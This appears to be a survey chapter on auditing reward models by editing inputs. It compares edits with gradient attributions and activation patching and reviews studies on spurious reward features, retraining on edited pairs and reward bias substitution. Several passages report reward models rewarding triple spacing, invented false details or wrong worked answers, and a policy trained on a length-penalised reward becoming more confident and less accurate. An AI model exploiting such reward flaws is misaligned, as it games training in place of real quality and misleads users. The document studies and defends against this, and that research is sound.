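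This is also one of the easiest findings to trust, since the edit leaves every word in place and off-target changes are unlikely. But it does not hold for every topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spacing on all 20 topics, the average reward difference was +2.37 for conspiracy theories and −3.68 for workplace emails. It was also negative for Python questions and explanations of science. The mean over the 20 topics is about 0.07, so a test that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

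The prompts asked about plausible events that had never happened, and many of the original answers said that they couldn't confirm them. One rewriter added an invented quotation: "Continental Times editor-in-chief Jane Doe said, 'That's false.'" The researchers suspected that this was a special case of something more general, so they wrote their own attribute. It told the rewriters to add specific, subtly false details about the event without changing the answer's length, its tone or whether it refused the request. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as with the quotations. A lead of that size corresponds to about a 93% chance of being chosen, but the judge preferred the edited answers only 15.6% of the time.

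Reward models may give higher scores to apparent content without being able to check it. This could explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, since their vague answers made many claims, while the originals here often made none.

### Explanations that must survive an edit

A related approach explains a reward model's preference between one pair of answers at a time. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues introduced contrastive explanations, which start from a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. A language model edits the answers along each attribute, and the explanation consists of the attributes whose edits change the reward model's preference. The method tests every explanation with an edit, but it can't find attributes outside the list, and an attribute like clarity covers many different changes.

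The program of He and colleagues lets a language model propose any behaviour it likes, then tests the proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The researchers first trained small language models to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then had these models produce several explanations for each pair, tested them with both edits, and trained the models to favour the explanations that passed. The table shows the share that passed both edits on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each:

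| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating GPT-4o | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on the edit results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to contrastive explanations. GPT-4o picked only three attributes from the fixed list for each pair, whereas the original method tries all of them. Broad attributes are also hard to add with a small edit.

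Some explanations probably also failed without a proper test, because the behaviour didn't distinguish the two answers or the rewriter couldn't make a suitable edit. GPT-4o's explanations for FsfairX passed the adding test 46% of the time and the removing test 44% of the time, both below the 50% that random changes in score would give. A general tendency to score edited text lower would not explain both figures, since it would help explanations pass the removing test. But the test is lenient in counting any change in the right direction, however small.

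Even with these caveats, a plausible explanation is weak evidence until it is tested. When a judge model saw only the two answers and one of GPT-4o's explanations, it identified the answer FsfairX had scored higher 75% of the time. It did equally well with contrastive explanations, although far fewer of those passed both edits. An explanation can predict which answer scored higher by describing a real difference between the two, even if the reward model responds to a different one. Asking a language model why one answer scored higher is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but most of GPT-4o's did not pass when the researchers edited the answers.

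An explanation that does pass can reveal a clear mistake in the reward model. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 2.391 to an answer of v = 4 and 4.812 to an answer of v = 24 with worked steps. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the first answer raised its score by 1.312, and removing the steps from the second lowered its score by 3.586, so the model rewarded the steps even though both answers were wrong.

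To find faults of this kind systematically, He and colleagues looked at pairs where the reward model disagreed with people and kept the explanations that passed both edits. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they derived six suspicious behaviours:

- repeating the same content at greater length;
- using more polished or formal language;
- restating what the user has said;
- adding loosely related topics;
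- sounding more decisive;
- adding precise statements of uncertainty.

People may have preferred the other answer for a reason unrelated to the behaviour, so this filter doesn't prove that the behaviour itself is unwelcome. In the overconfidence results of Fein and colleagues, five reward models penalised "I'm not entirely sure", whereas RM-Mistral-7B appears, from the last item, to reward a figure such as "80–90% confidence". The two studies used different reward models, so testing whether the wording makes the difference would require adding both phrases to the same answers and scoring them with the same model.

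## Edited inputs compared with gradients and other attributions

Each edit tests one change, which a person or program has to choose. A gradient covers every part of the input in a single computation, so auditing a learned reward would take much less work if gradients could replace edits. They can for very small changes. For larger changes, it depends on how the reward behaves between the original input and the edited one.

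### From a gradient to a reward difference

Let x be the input as a list of numbers, such as the grey values of a screen, and let d be the list of changes that an edit makes to them. The gradient gives an estimate of the reward difference:

Δ = R(x + d) − R(x) ≈ ∇R(x) · d.

The gradient ∇R(x) contains one slope for each input value. The gradient-based estimate of how much an edit changes the reward multiplies each slope by the change in that value and adds up the results. If the slope at one pixel is 0.2 and the edit raises that pixel by 0.5, the pixel contributes 0.1 to the estimate.

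The exact reward difference comes from making the edit gradually and adding up the slopes along the way:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇R(x + αd) · d dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the original input) to 1 (the edited input). The estimate is exact if the slopes never change along this path. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out the error for changes to a network's internal values, and the same algebra applies to its inputs. For an edit to two features, the error is

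½H₁₁d₁² + H₁₂d₁d₂ + ½H₂₂d₂² + smaller terms,

where the H's are second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change.

Doubling the edit d therefore doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples the error. The middle term is an interaction, in which changing one feature alters the slope of the other. A sum of separate slopes cannot include this effect.

Saturation causes a more serious failure. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a linear estimate from the gradient gives no change in output when x is set to 0, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

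The formula is also harder to apply to text. A reward model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the formula still works for replacing one token with another, even though the points between their embeddings do not correspond to any token. But adding a sentence changes the number of tokens, so there is no d to multiply by. Many of the edits that matter most for reward models, such as lengthening an answer or turning it into a list, therefore have no gradient estimate of this kind.

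### When removing one goal changes nothing

An invented example shows that edits can fail in the same way. Suppose a reward is

R = 1 − min(1, g₁ + g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are 1 if a goal is visible and 0 if it is not. This is the rule that Michaud and colleagues first conjectured for their gridworld, in which any visible goal brings the reward down to 0.

| g₁ | g₂ | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
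| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both goals are present, both gradients are 0. Removing either goal also leaves the reward at 0, but removing both raises it to 1. An auditor who looked only at the gradients, or who removed the goals only one at a time, would conclude that the reward ignores them.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes the same point with a small network that is the mirror image of this example. The problem could easily have arisen in the real gridworld, where a second visible goal lowered the learned reward only slightly.

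Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does detect both goals. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and gives each feature its share of the path integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂R/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With an empty scene as the baseline, both slopes are −1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each goal gets −0.5. These add up to −1, the reward of the two-goal scene minus that of the empty scene. But with a one-goal scene as the baseline, the reward is 0 all along the path, so both goals get 0.

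Even with the empty baseline, the shares do not predict the effect of removing one goal. The reward 1 − 0.5g₁ − 0.5g₂ gives each goal the same share of −0.5, but with that reward, removing one goal raises the output by 0.5. Scoring a single picture with one goal would distinguish the two rewards.

Shapley values are another way to divide the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect when the features are added to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order. In the goal example, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature −0.5, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Shapley values split the output of 1 equally, whereas integrated gradients assigns all of it to x₁, even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

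Editing several features together can reveal an interaction that editing one feature misses. Testing every combination of k features takes 2ᵏ evaluations, which is easy for two goals but infeasible for a whole screen.

### Attributions that add up

The two rewards with identical shares illustrate a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods with two properties that people often consider desirable:

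- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether somebody who sees only a feature's attribution can tell which of two things the network does when that feature changes near the input. The output might rise in one case and fall in the other, or it might change in one case and stay the same in the other. They prove that

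specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly saying that it is absent. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The proof works because these attributions also depend on how the network behaves far from the input, along the path to the baseline. For any behaviour near the input, there are networks with that behaviour and any chosen attribution value. The proof needs only piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ordinary neural networks can easily represent.

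This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be better behaved than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution's sign disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and compared the attributions with how the network's output changed when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to reward audits than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas an auditor would usually edit a whole object.

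The theorem also does not rule out one useful case, in which the baseline is the edited input. Completeness then means that the attributions add up to the reward difference for exactly that edit. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, while scoring the original and the edited input takes two. The extra calls add only a breakdown of the difference by pixel or token.

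Plain gradients do not depend on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they correctly identify whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. For larger changes, the method they can guarantee is to change the input many times and look at the output. For one feature, n random changes of size up to δ give no false alarms and detect a sensitivity with probability

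1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations detect the sensitivity 92% of the time. For ten features that may interact, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations to get above 90%. An editor who removes the watermark as a whole needs only one extra evaluation, but learns only what happens when it is gone.

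### Saliency maps tested by changing the game

Michaud and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to form hypotheses and edited inputs to test them. They used plain gradients for the gridworld, because each cell is a separate feature, and occlusion maps for Atari, because a feature there is a block of pixels and changing one pixel may have no effect. They also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, and found that all four performed poorly. They gave no measurements for these four methods, so the finding is based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

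They concluded overall that the maps are "conservative", meaning that the maps highlight major problems but also many changes in the reward that make no difference to a policy trained on it. Edits have the same limitation, since a second goal distorted the learned reward but a policy trained on that reward still did well.

A map can also miss something, so "conservative" is a little misleading. For example, saturation could explain the small gradients for the earlier gridworld image.

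Atrey and colleagues ran the most direct test of saliency claims in Atari games, though they studied policies rather than rewards. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of the games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the screen to match. After each change, they made one saliency map from gradients, one from blurring and one from hiding whole objects.

They first tested the claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was highly salient in their agent's maps. If this was because the agent recognised tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the saliency weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern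 did not return.

The maps also gave almost no indication that the edits to Amidar's score display would make the agent play worse. Under all four edits, saliency on the score changed over time much as it did without them, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.27) with changes in the reward the agent collected.

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues examined the enemies in Amidar, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, this was true of one enemy, whose distance from the player had a correlation of −0.275 with its saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was −0.028. For all five enemies, the correlations after such moves were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was statistically significant. Something else about the game had apparently made the one enemy more salient at times when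 it happened to be nearby.

The Breakout and enemy tests measured the saliency map rather than the agent's behavior. An agent could therefore still aim at tunnels even though its maps change when the tunnel moves. The tests show that the map is not enough to infer the aim. A learned reward is easier to test directly, because an auditor can move the object and read the new score.

### Estimating the effect of each token

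For text, the obvious edit is to replace one token and record the change in reward. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence in this way:

Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with token i replaced by a null token),

where E is the list of embeddings and the null token is one that carries little meaning. Doing this for N tokens takes N further forward passes, so they use the gradient estimate instead:

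Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e_null),

where eᵢ and e_null are the two tokens' embeddings and the gradient is taken at eᵢ. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every token.

They applied this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and used the results to decide which tokens in a step should get more of its reward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on whether its final answers were correct gave an average accuracy of 48.0% on seven maths benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6%, and dividing each step's score among its tokens in this way raised it to 53.8%.

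These gains show that the estimates are useful for training, but not that they match the values from exact replacements. Wu and colleagues did not report how well the two agree, and they describe such scores as potentially noisy. They also discard the sign, which is supposed to show whether a token raised or lowered the reward. Keeping the sign reduced accuracy from 53.8% to 52.6%. They suggest that positive and negative scores may have been unbalanced within a step, but another possible reason is that the estimates often had the wrong sign. Checking this would take little compute, since exact values for a 200-token step require 200 extra forward passes.

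Their choice of null token is also relevant to edits. The best results came from the padding token, which almost never occurs inside a solution. A vector of zeros gave 51.4% and the average of all embeddings gave 52.5%, perhaps because neither had appeared in the reward model's training. The worst choice was the marker that ends a response, at 50.3%. That marker is closely connected with whether an answer is complete, so inserting it changes more than removing a word does, which makes it an off-target change.

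In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also turned attributions into training rewards. They used SHAP and a related method, LIME, to estimate each token's share of the reward by masking different sets of tokens, scoring the results with a reward model, and fitting a linear model to the scores. They treat the shares as uncertain because such methods are sensitive to noise. They also argue that spreading the reward over tokens in this way leaves the best possible policy unchanged. If so, a policy could train well even on inaccurate shares, so success in training is weak evidence that an attribution is right.

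### Attribution inside the network

Some researchers have compared attributions with exact interventions for a network's internal components instead of its input. The usual intervention is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one text, replaces the values one component produces with the values it produces on another text, and records how the output changes. Patching resembles a state edit made partway through the network.

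In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) made this comparison for two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Each model's last step is a weighted sum, so the score splits exactly into contributions from 64 components, two for each of the 32 layers. Nadaf ranked the components by the size of their contributions, then patched each one with values from the rejected answer and ranked them again by the size of the effect.

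| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean rank correlation | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If the contributions predicted the effects of patching, these correlations would be close to 1. But each comes from a single preference pair, so the numbers could be quite different for other answers. They also do not measure how well input gradients predict the effects of edits, because the contributions are not gradients and Nadaf did not edit any inputs.

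The two measures disagree partly because they are defined differently. A contribution includes only what a component adds directly to the final sum, while a patching effect also includes the component's effects on every later component. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from the last three layers and the largest patching effects from the first two. Replacing the first layer's output is nearly the same as replacing the text, so a large effect is expected there.

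Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late components to redundancy, with parallel parts of the network compensating for the change. Redundancy cannot fully explain the last component's small effect, since only a normalisation step comes after it. That component may have contributed about the same amount to both answers, in which case swapping its values would change little.

Researchers have tested gradient estimates more directly on ordinary language models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching with the first-order formula, using the change in a component's values as d. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, a 2023 paper, reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of exact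 effects, depending on the model and the task.

Errors in the gradient estimate can change which parts of a model seem to matter. One component of GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which put its effect at less than a quarter of the true size. *AtP* (2024) traces many such misses to saturation in the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the others.

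Researchers can limit exact measurements to the components that most need them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports one GPT-2 test in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and Wang use second derivatives to flag unreliable estimates and correct only those. In one GPT-2 test, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting everything, with 28% of the computation.

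Their correction would not solve the two-goal example in a single step, because the second derivatives there are also 0. They also have a version that divides the change into smaller steps and recomputes the slopes at each one. With five steps, it would estimate that removing both goals raises the reward by 0.8, close to the true value of 1, but somebody would still have to think of removing both.

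### Cost, coverage and what a result can refute

The methods differ mainly in what they cover and in which claims they can show to be false:

| Method | Cost for one input | Coverage | Resolution | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | every input value, for tiny changes | one pixel or token | a slope other than 0 refutes "the reward ignores this value" |
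| Occlusion map | one forward pass per patch | the whole screen, one patch at a time | the size of the blur | a change refutes "the reward ignores this region" |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls | every input value, relative to one baseline | one pixel or token | a share other than 0 refutes "the reward ignores this value all along the path" |
| One edit | one extra forward pass, plus making the edit | only the change made | an object, a phrase or a property of the text | any rule that predicts a different reward for the edited input |
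| All combinations of k edits | 2ᵏ forward passes | only the k chosen features | the same as for one edit | claims about how those features combine |
| Activation patching | one forward pass per component | internal components | one layer or smaller | claims about what happens when that component's values change |

For every method in the table, a result of 0 is much weaker evidence than a nonzero result. A zero gradient is compatible with any response to a large change. An edit that leaves the reward unchanged refutes rules that predicted a change for that input, but the reward may still depend on the feature when something else is missing.

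The computation needed also depends on how well the auditor can guess what the reward responds to. In one run on an A100 processor, Nadaf needed about 10 seconds to compute the contributions for a pair of answers and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 components. In the gridworld, the two images contain 242 cells. One backward pass gives all 242 slopes, while changing each cell separately takes 242 forward passes and changing every pair takes 29,161. An auditor who suspects that the reward depends on visible goals can erase them all and test this with one forward pass.

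## How far a result holds beyond the edits that were tried

A reward difference shows how one network responded to one change in one input. Investigators usually want to make a broader claim, such as "this reward model favours lists". That claim may be wrong for other prompts, for answers that already contain a list, or for answers that change in several ways at once.

### Other prompts

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B with two sets of prompts. One had 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, and the other had 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks.

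| Added feature | Broad mixture | How-to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Bold type | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Exclamations | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Each feature's effect has the same sign in both columns, but the sizes differ. Lists had almost no effect in the broad mixture and the largest effect of all on how-to requests. An average over a mixture of topics is

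Δ(mixture) = Σ pₜ Δₜ,

where pₜ is topic t's share of the prompts and Δₜ is the effect on that topic. If how-to requests made up 5% of the mixture, they would add about 0.12 to the average, and an average drop of just 0.10 on the other prompts would cancel almost all of it.

Triple spacing clearly raised the reward on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it on seven. Wang and colleagues noticed that the rises came mostly from conversational prompts that call for plain text. The reward fell on requests for Python code and web pages, but it fell most on workplace emails, which are also plain text, so whether a new topic calls for plain text does not reliably predict the effect. A developer who has measured each topic separately can use the formula to estimate the average effect for a different mixture of those topics.

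### Adding and removing

If two texts differ only in one attribute and adding it raises the score by 0.5, removing it lowers the score by 0.5, because the network gives each text a fixed score. The average effects of adding and removing an attribute can still differ in size, because people add it to answers that lack it and remove it from answers that have it, and these may be different kinds of answers.

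Reber and colleagues report that the average effect on the untreated (ATU) and the average effect on the treated (ATT) can differ substantially, and they compare the two in an appendix figure. They see no general reason to expect them to match, since human preferences are often asymmetric too.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a list adds 2.30 to the score of a how-to answer and nothing to the score of any other answer. A dataset has 100 how-to answers, 80 of which have lists, and 900 other answers, 90 of which have lists.

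- Removing the list from the 170 answers that have one lowers the score by 80 × 2.30 / 170 = 1.08 on average.
- Adding a list to the 830 answers that lack one raises the score by 20 × 2.30 / 830 = 0.06 on average.

Both numbers are correct. The larger one measures how much lists contribute to the scores of answers that already have them, and the smaller one measures how much answers without lists would gain from adding one.

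Many studies test edits in only one direction. Wang and colleagues mostly measured additions. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues only removed surface properties, and only from the chosen answer in each pair. They list this as a limitation, since rejected answers may contain the same cues.

### Several edits at once

Two edits, A and B, interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is

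I = R(both) − R(only A) − R(only B) + R(neither).

Measuring how two edits interact takes four scores for each input, one for the original, one for each edit alone, and one for both together. In the gridworld of Michaud and colleagues, the first visible goal lowered the reward by about 1 and the second lowered it only slightly more, so doubling the effect of one goal would have overestimated the effect of two. If the reward is saturated, making edits one at a time can miss a feature completely.

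The 17 candidate features that Wang and colleagues tested at the end of their search form 136 pairs. Scoring the pairs would take little computing time, but someone would have to check that the rewriter had made both edits properly. A sensible place to start would be pairs of features that often occur together in real answers, such as length and a confident tone.

### Inputs unlike the training data

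An edit can produce an input unlike anything in the network's training data, which then did not constrain the network's output for that input. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from six open language models, and none had triple spaces between words. Four of the other 16 candidate features were also absent, including the closing phrase "Hope this helps!". A feature missing from these samples may still be common in the reward model's training data, which is quite likely for "Hope this helps!" but much less likely for triple spacing.

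The reward model may have been reacting to how odd the triple-spaced text looked. The search produced some evidence against this. Typing errors and repeated words also made text on the same topic (politics) look odd, but they lowered the reward. A general preference for odd text would have raised it in all three cases. The comparison is rough, because tripling every space changes much more of the text than adding a few typing errors.

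A better control would be an edit of the same size that looks about as odd but leaves the feature in question alone. Some possible pairs are:

| Edit | Control edit |
|---|---|
| blank out the score display in a game | blank out a rectangle of the same size in an empty part of the screen |
| put two extra spaces between words | put the same number of extra spaces at the ends of paragraphs |
| add an invented quotation to an answer | add a sentence of the same length without a quotation |
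| add a second goal to a gridworld | add a block of an unfamiliar shade in the same cell |

The investigator can then subtract the control's reward difference from the edit's. If the two differences are about equal, the experiment provides no evidence that the feature itself matters. Several controls are better than one, since any single control may have an effect of its own.

The act of rewriting a text can change its score. When Reber and colleagues rewrote answers from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations, to reverse the sentiment and then rewrote them again to restore it, the distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted. The double rewrite controls for this effect, but it can't help when the attribute itself is unnatural.

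Another option is to use only natural text. Wang and colleagues describe a definition of bias that compares a language model's answers that happen to have an attribute with those that don't. They did not use it because rare attributes would hardly ever appear in the samples. This definition would also bring back the problem with comparing group averages.

### What a clean result covers

If n randomly chosen edits reveal no fault, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of all such edits would reveal one. For 300 edits, that limit is about 1%. The limit applies only to the kind of edits that were sampled, so finding no fault in a thousand edits to answer length does not show whether the reward responds to flattery.

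Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to find out what their search might miss. They chose three features: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. One copy of the model added a bonus to the scores of answers with the feature, and another copy, which stood in for the judge, subtracted the same amount. They added random noise to both scores, then checked whether a language model that read the scored answers would propose the planted feature.

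Success rates were reported under different conditions, but without an overall count of recovered biases. Each rate is imprecise because it came from only ten trials. With seven successes in ten, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The planted feature was easiest to find when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not.

In the test with affirmative openings, the language model could still propose the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was not relying only on differences between high- and low-scoring answers. It may suggest familiar features regardless of the scores. If so, the test gives little evidence of how well the search finds unfamiliar ones. The test also covered only the first step of the search, and triple spacing emerged in a later round.

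The results for triple spacing give a more realistic idea of what the search misses. Triple spacing clearly raised the reward on 11 topics, but the final candidate list includes it only for politics. For five of the other ten topics, including medical advice and ethical dilemmas, the search produced no candidates. Wang and colleagues reported the judge's strong preference against triple spacing only for politics, but it would probably apply to other topics too.

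An investigator can check every possible answer only if the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 answers for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. One model gave 4.562 to "LOVE" and 4.344 to "love". Near the bottom of its ranking, "blacks" and "pathologist" both scored −9.250, close to "killers" at −9.312. An investigator who chose the words by hand might have tested the names of demographic groups, but would be unlikely to have included "pathologist".

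Even a complete ranking applies to only one model and one prompt. The rankings differed greatly between reward models, including models from the same developer. With the original prompt, the models also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, and a negative prompt reversed this.

Checking every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. At 1,000 answers a second, scoring every single token in the Gemma vocabulary would take about four minutes, and scoring every pair would take about two years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which covers only some of the possibilities.

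### Retraining on edited pairs

Training a reward model on the edits is another way to test how far a result extends beyond them. If training on edits to some features makes the model more reliable when other features change, the model has learned something more general than those edits.

The best evidence for this comes from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Crome, trains a reward model without anyone having to list the spurious features. A language model identifies the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or worsens one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. It also learns to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither is relevant.

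Crome was tested on reWordBench, which makes 23 kinds of changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome had not trained on any of these changes, but in one setting it ranked answers more accurately than the comparison models on 21 of the 23, with an overall gain of up to 9.1%.

Part of this advantage comes from ranking answers better in general. In the same setting, Crome's accuracy was still 19.78% lower on the changed inputs than on the ordinary ones, compared with 21.54% lower for RRM, an earlier training method. Crome was slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of six comparisons, and worse on difficult chat questions in three of six.

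Retraining on edited pairs helped less, and less consistently, in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) than in DynaCF. It raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 percentage points on three benchmarks, but one of the models got worse on two of them. The paper's own method adjusts only the weights of the last layer, to reduce the reward model's dependence on attributes such as length or confidence, and it raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

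BiasReducer chooses which attributes to correct separately for each new dataset. On one benchmark, correcting the single attribute that had worked best on the original data produced a gain of only 1.0 point, compared with 6.0 when the researchers chose a single attribute for each dataset. A bias that matters most in one collection of answers may therefore be unimportant in another.

DynaCF uses edited answers to decide which training pairs get less weight, but doesn't train on the edited answers themselves. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are poor guides to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only reached chance. These gains are weak evidence about unedited features, because the edits and the benchmark both concern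 surface style.

DynaCF also provides evidence that an edit's result can become outdated as a reward model trains. When Liu and colleagues measured the smaller model's sensitivity to surface features only once, before training, and used those measurements throughout, its accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, which was worse than without reweighting. It reached the 50.0% only when they repeated the measurements during training.

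### Correcting a robot's reward by moving objects

The same question about spurious features comes up in robotics. When a person pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the cup beside it, so the robot can't tell which object to avoid. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026) suggests moving the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. Because only the laptop has moved, it must be the reason for the correction.

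The researchers placed a laptop and a cup side by side, then moved the laptop to see whether the learned feature would follow it. Every network they trained on arm corrections learned to avoid the area where the two objects had originally stood. One version of their method, FERRET, learned a feature close to the correct one from scene edits.

The successful version received the position of the robot's gripper relative to each object. For this network, moving the laptop to the left is the same as moving the gripper to the right, so what it learns from one kind of correction also applies to the other. Two other versions, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too large an area. They did better in a separate test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Whether a correction generalises therefore depends on both the network and the edit.

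The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. Other people might move several objects at once, and it would again be unclear why they made the correction.

### When a correction shifts the problem

A reward model can stop responding to the feature that an investigator tested and still cause new problems in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with Skywork-V2-8B after subtracting a penalty for length:

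corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The model was trained four times at each penalty weight (λ = 0, 4 and 8). As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

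Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think that once training could no longer raise reward through length, it did so through confidence instead. One possible reason is that expressing doubt takes tokens, so a length penalty discourages it. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

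They also prove that tests on a fixed set of texts cannot rule out such outcomes. The proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and true quality. The learned reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. The reward model and the test texts stay the same throughout, and only the policy before training varies. Its features follow a normal distribution with variances of 1, so training shifts their averages by

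Σc / β,

where Σ contains the correlations between the features, c contains the reward's weights, and β controls how close the policy must stay to its starting point. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Σ₁₂/β and average quality by −Σ₁₃/β, where Σ₁₂ and Σ₁₃ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. With β = 1, four different starting policies give four outcomes:

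| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward is the same function in all four cases, so any edit would produce the same reward difference in each. Distinguishing the cases would require information about the starting policy or the trained one, even with unlimited edits and perfect knowledge of the test texts' true quality.

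The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature. In the third row, confidence falls, which many people would consider an improvement. Confidence would rise, as it did in the experiment, only if length and confidence were negatively correlated.

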